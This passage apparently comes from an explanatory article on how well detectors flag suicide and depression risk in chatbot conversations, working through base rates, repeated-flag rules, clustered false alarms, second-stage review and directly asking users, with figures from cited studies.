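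The share of correct alerts depends heavily on who is using the chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues used a screening model on the random sample of conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, about one in a hundred of which showed signs of risk. The model's specificity was 99.2%, close to the hypothetical detector's, but six of its 11 flags (54.5%) were correct.

In the psychologists' test, about two thirds of the conversations were risky, and 92% of the system's alerts were correct. If only 1% of conversations were risky, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 92 of every 10,000 conversations and wrongly flag 1,485, so about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

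### What waiting gains and costs

Evidence from several messages can raise that share. Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks a million people, 500 of whom are at risk and show it in every message. The table compares alerts after one, two or three flags in a row. In the middle columns, false flags are independent. In the last two, a harmless user who gets one false flag has a 50% chance of getting another on the next message, as might happen to someone writing a crime novel.

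| Flags needed | At-risk people found | False alarms, independent | Correct alerts | False alarms, clustered | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 451 | 100 | 82% | 4,998 | 8% |
| 3 | 429 | 1 | 99.8% | 2,499 | 15% |

Waiting for two more messages before raising an alert removes nearly all the false alarms if the detector's errors are independent. If the errors cluster, most alerts are still wrong, and the detector finds 46 fewer people at risk.

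Real data look more like the clustered case. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes a system that looks for depression in people's Reddit discussions, one discussion at a time. In a validation test with 179 people, 20 of them depressed, the system raised 17 false alarms when it alerted after a single confident score and 16 when it waited for three in a row. Waiting moved the median alert from round 5 to round 6. Nine people without depression, some of whom wrote with empathy about it, scored above 0.90 throughout, so no amount of waiting would have separated them from people who were depressed.

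How much a delay matters depends on the danger. The scoring rule in Chiu's task barely penalizes waiting until about round 45, which may be reasonable for depression. In Zane Shamblin's last conversation, a detector that waited for more evidence after his first plain statement would have wasted time. Requiring several flags in a row also fails when signs are scattered. If one message in five, at random, shows the danger, a given run of three messages has a less than 1% chance of triggering three correct flags.

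Some delay is unavoidable when the evidence is weak. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for the moment when a stream of scores changes, aiming to keep both false alarms and delay low. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculates the shortest possible delay in detecting where a model starts making things up within a reply. At a 1% false alarm rate, the minimum is about 1.3 tokens, while the paper's detector took 11 to 13 on the cases it caught. A similar minimum for distress would be hard to calculate because it requires knowing when the danger began, and psychologists often disagree about that.

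A second check can remove false alarms without waiting for another message. Areias and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5-chat does this check. On one set of single prompts, it cut false alarms from 10.0% to 1.6% of harmless prompts, while sensitivity fell by only about one percentage point. If a review worked equally well on the hypothetical detector's flags, it would raise the share of correct alerts from 4.5% to about 23%. *SafeDream* applies a similar idea to running totals, doing extra analysis when the total is close to the threshold but hasn't crossed it.

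The chatbot can also ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts. Suppose 60% of people at risk would say yes, as would 1% of everyone else. After one flag, a yes would raise the chance that the user is at risk from 4.5% to about 74%. A no would lower it to about 1.9%, which is still nearly 40 times the rate before the flag, so a detector shouldn't reset its score to zero when the user says everything is fine.
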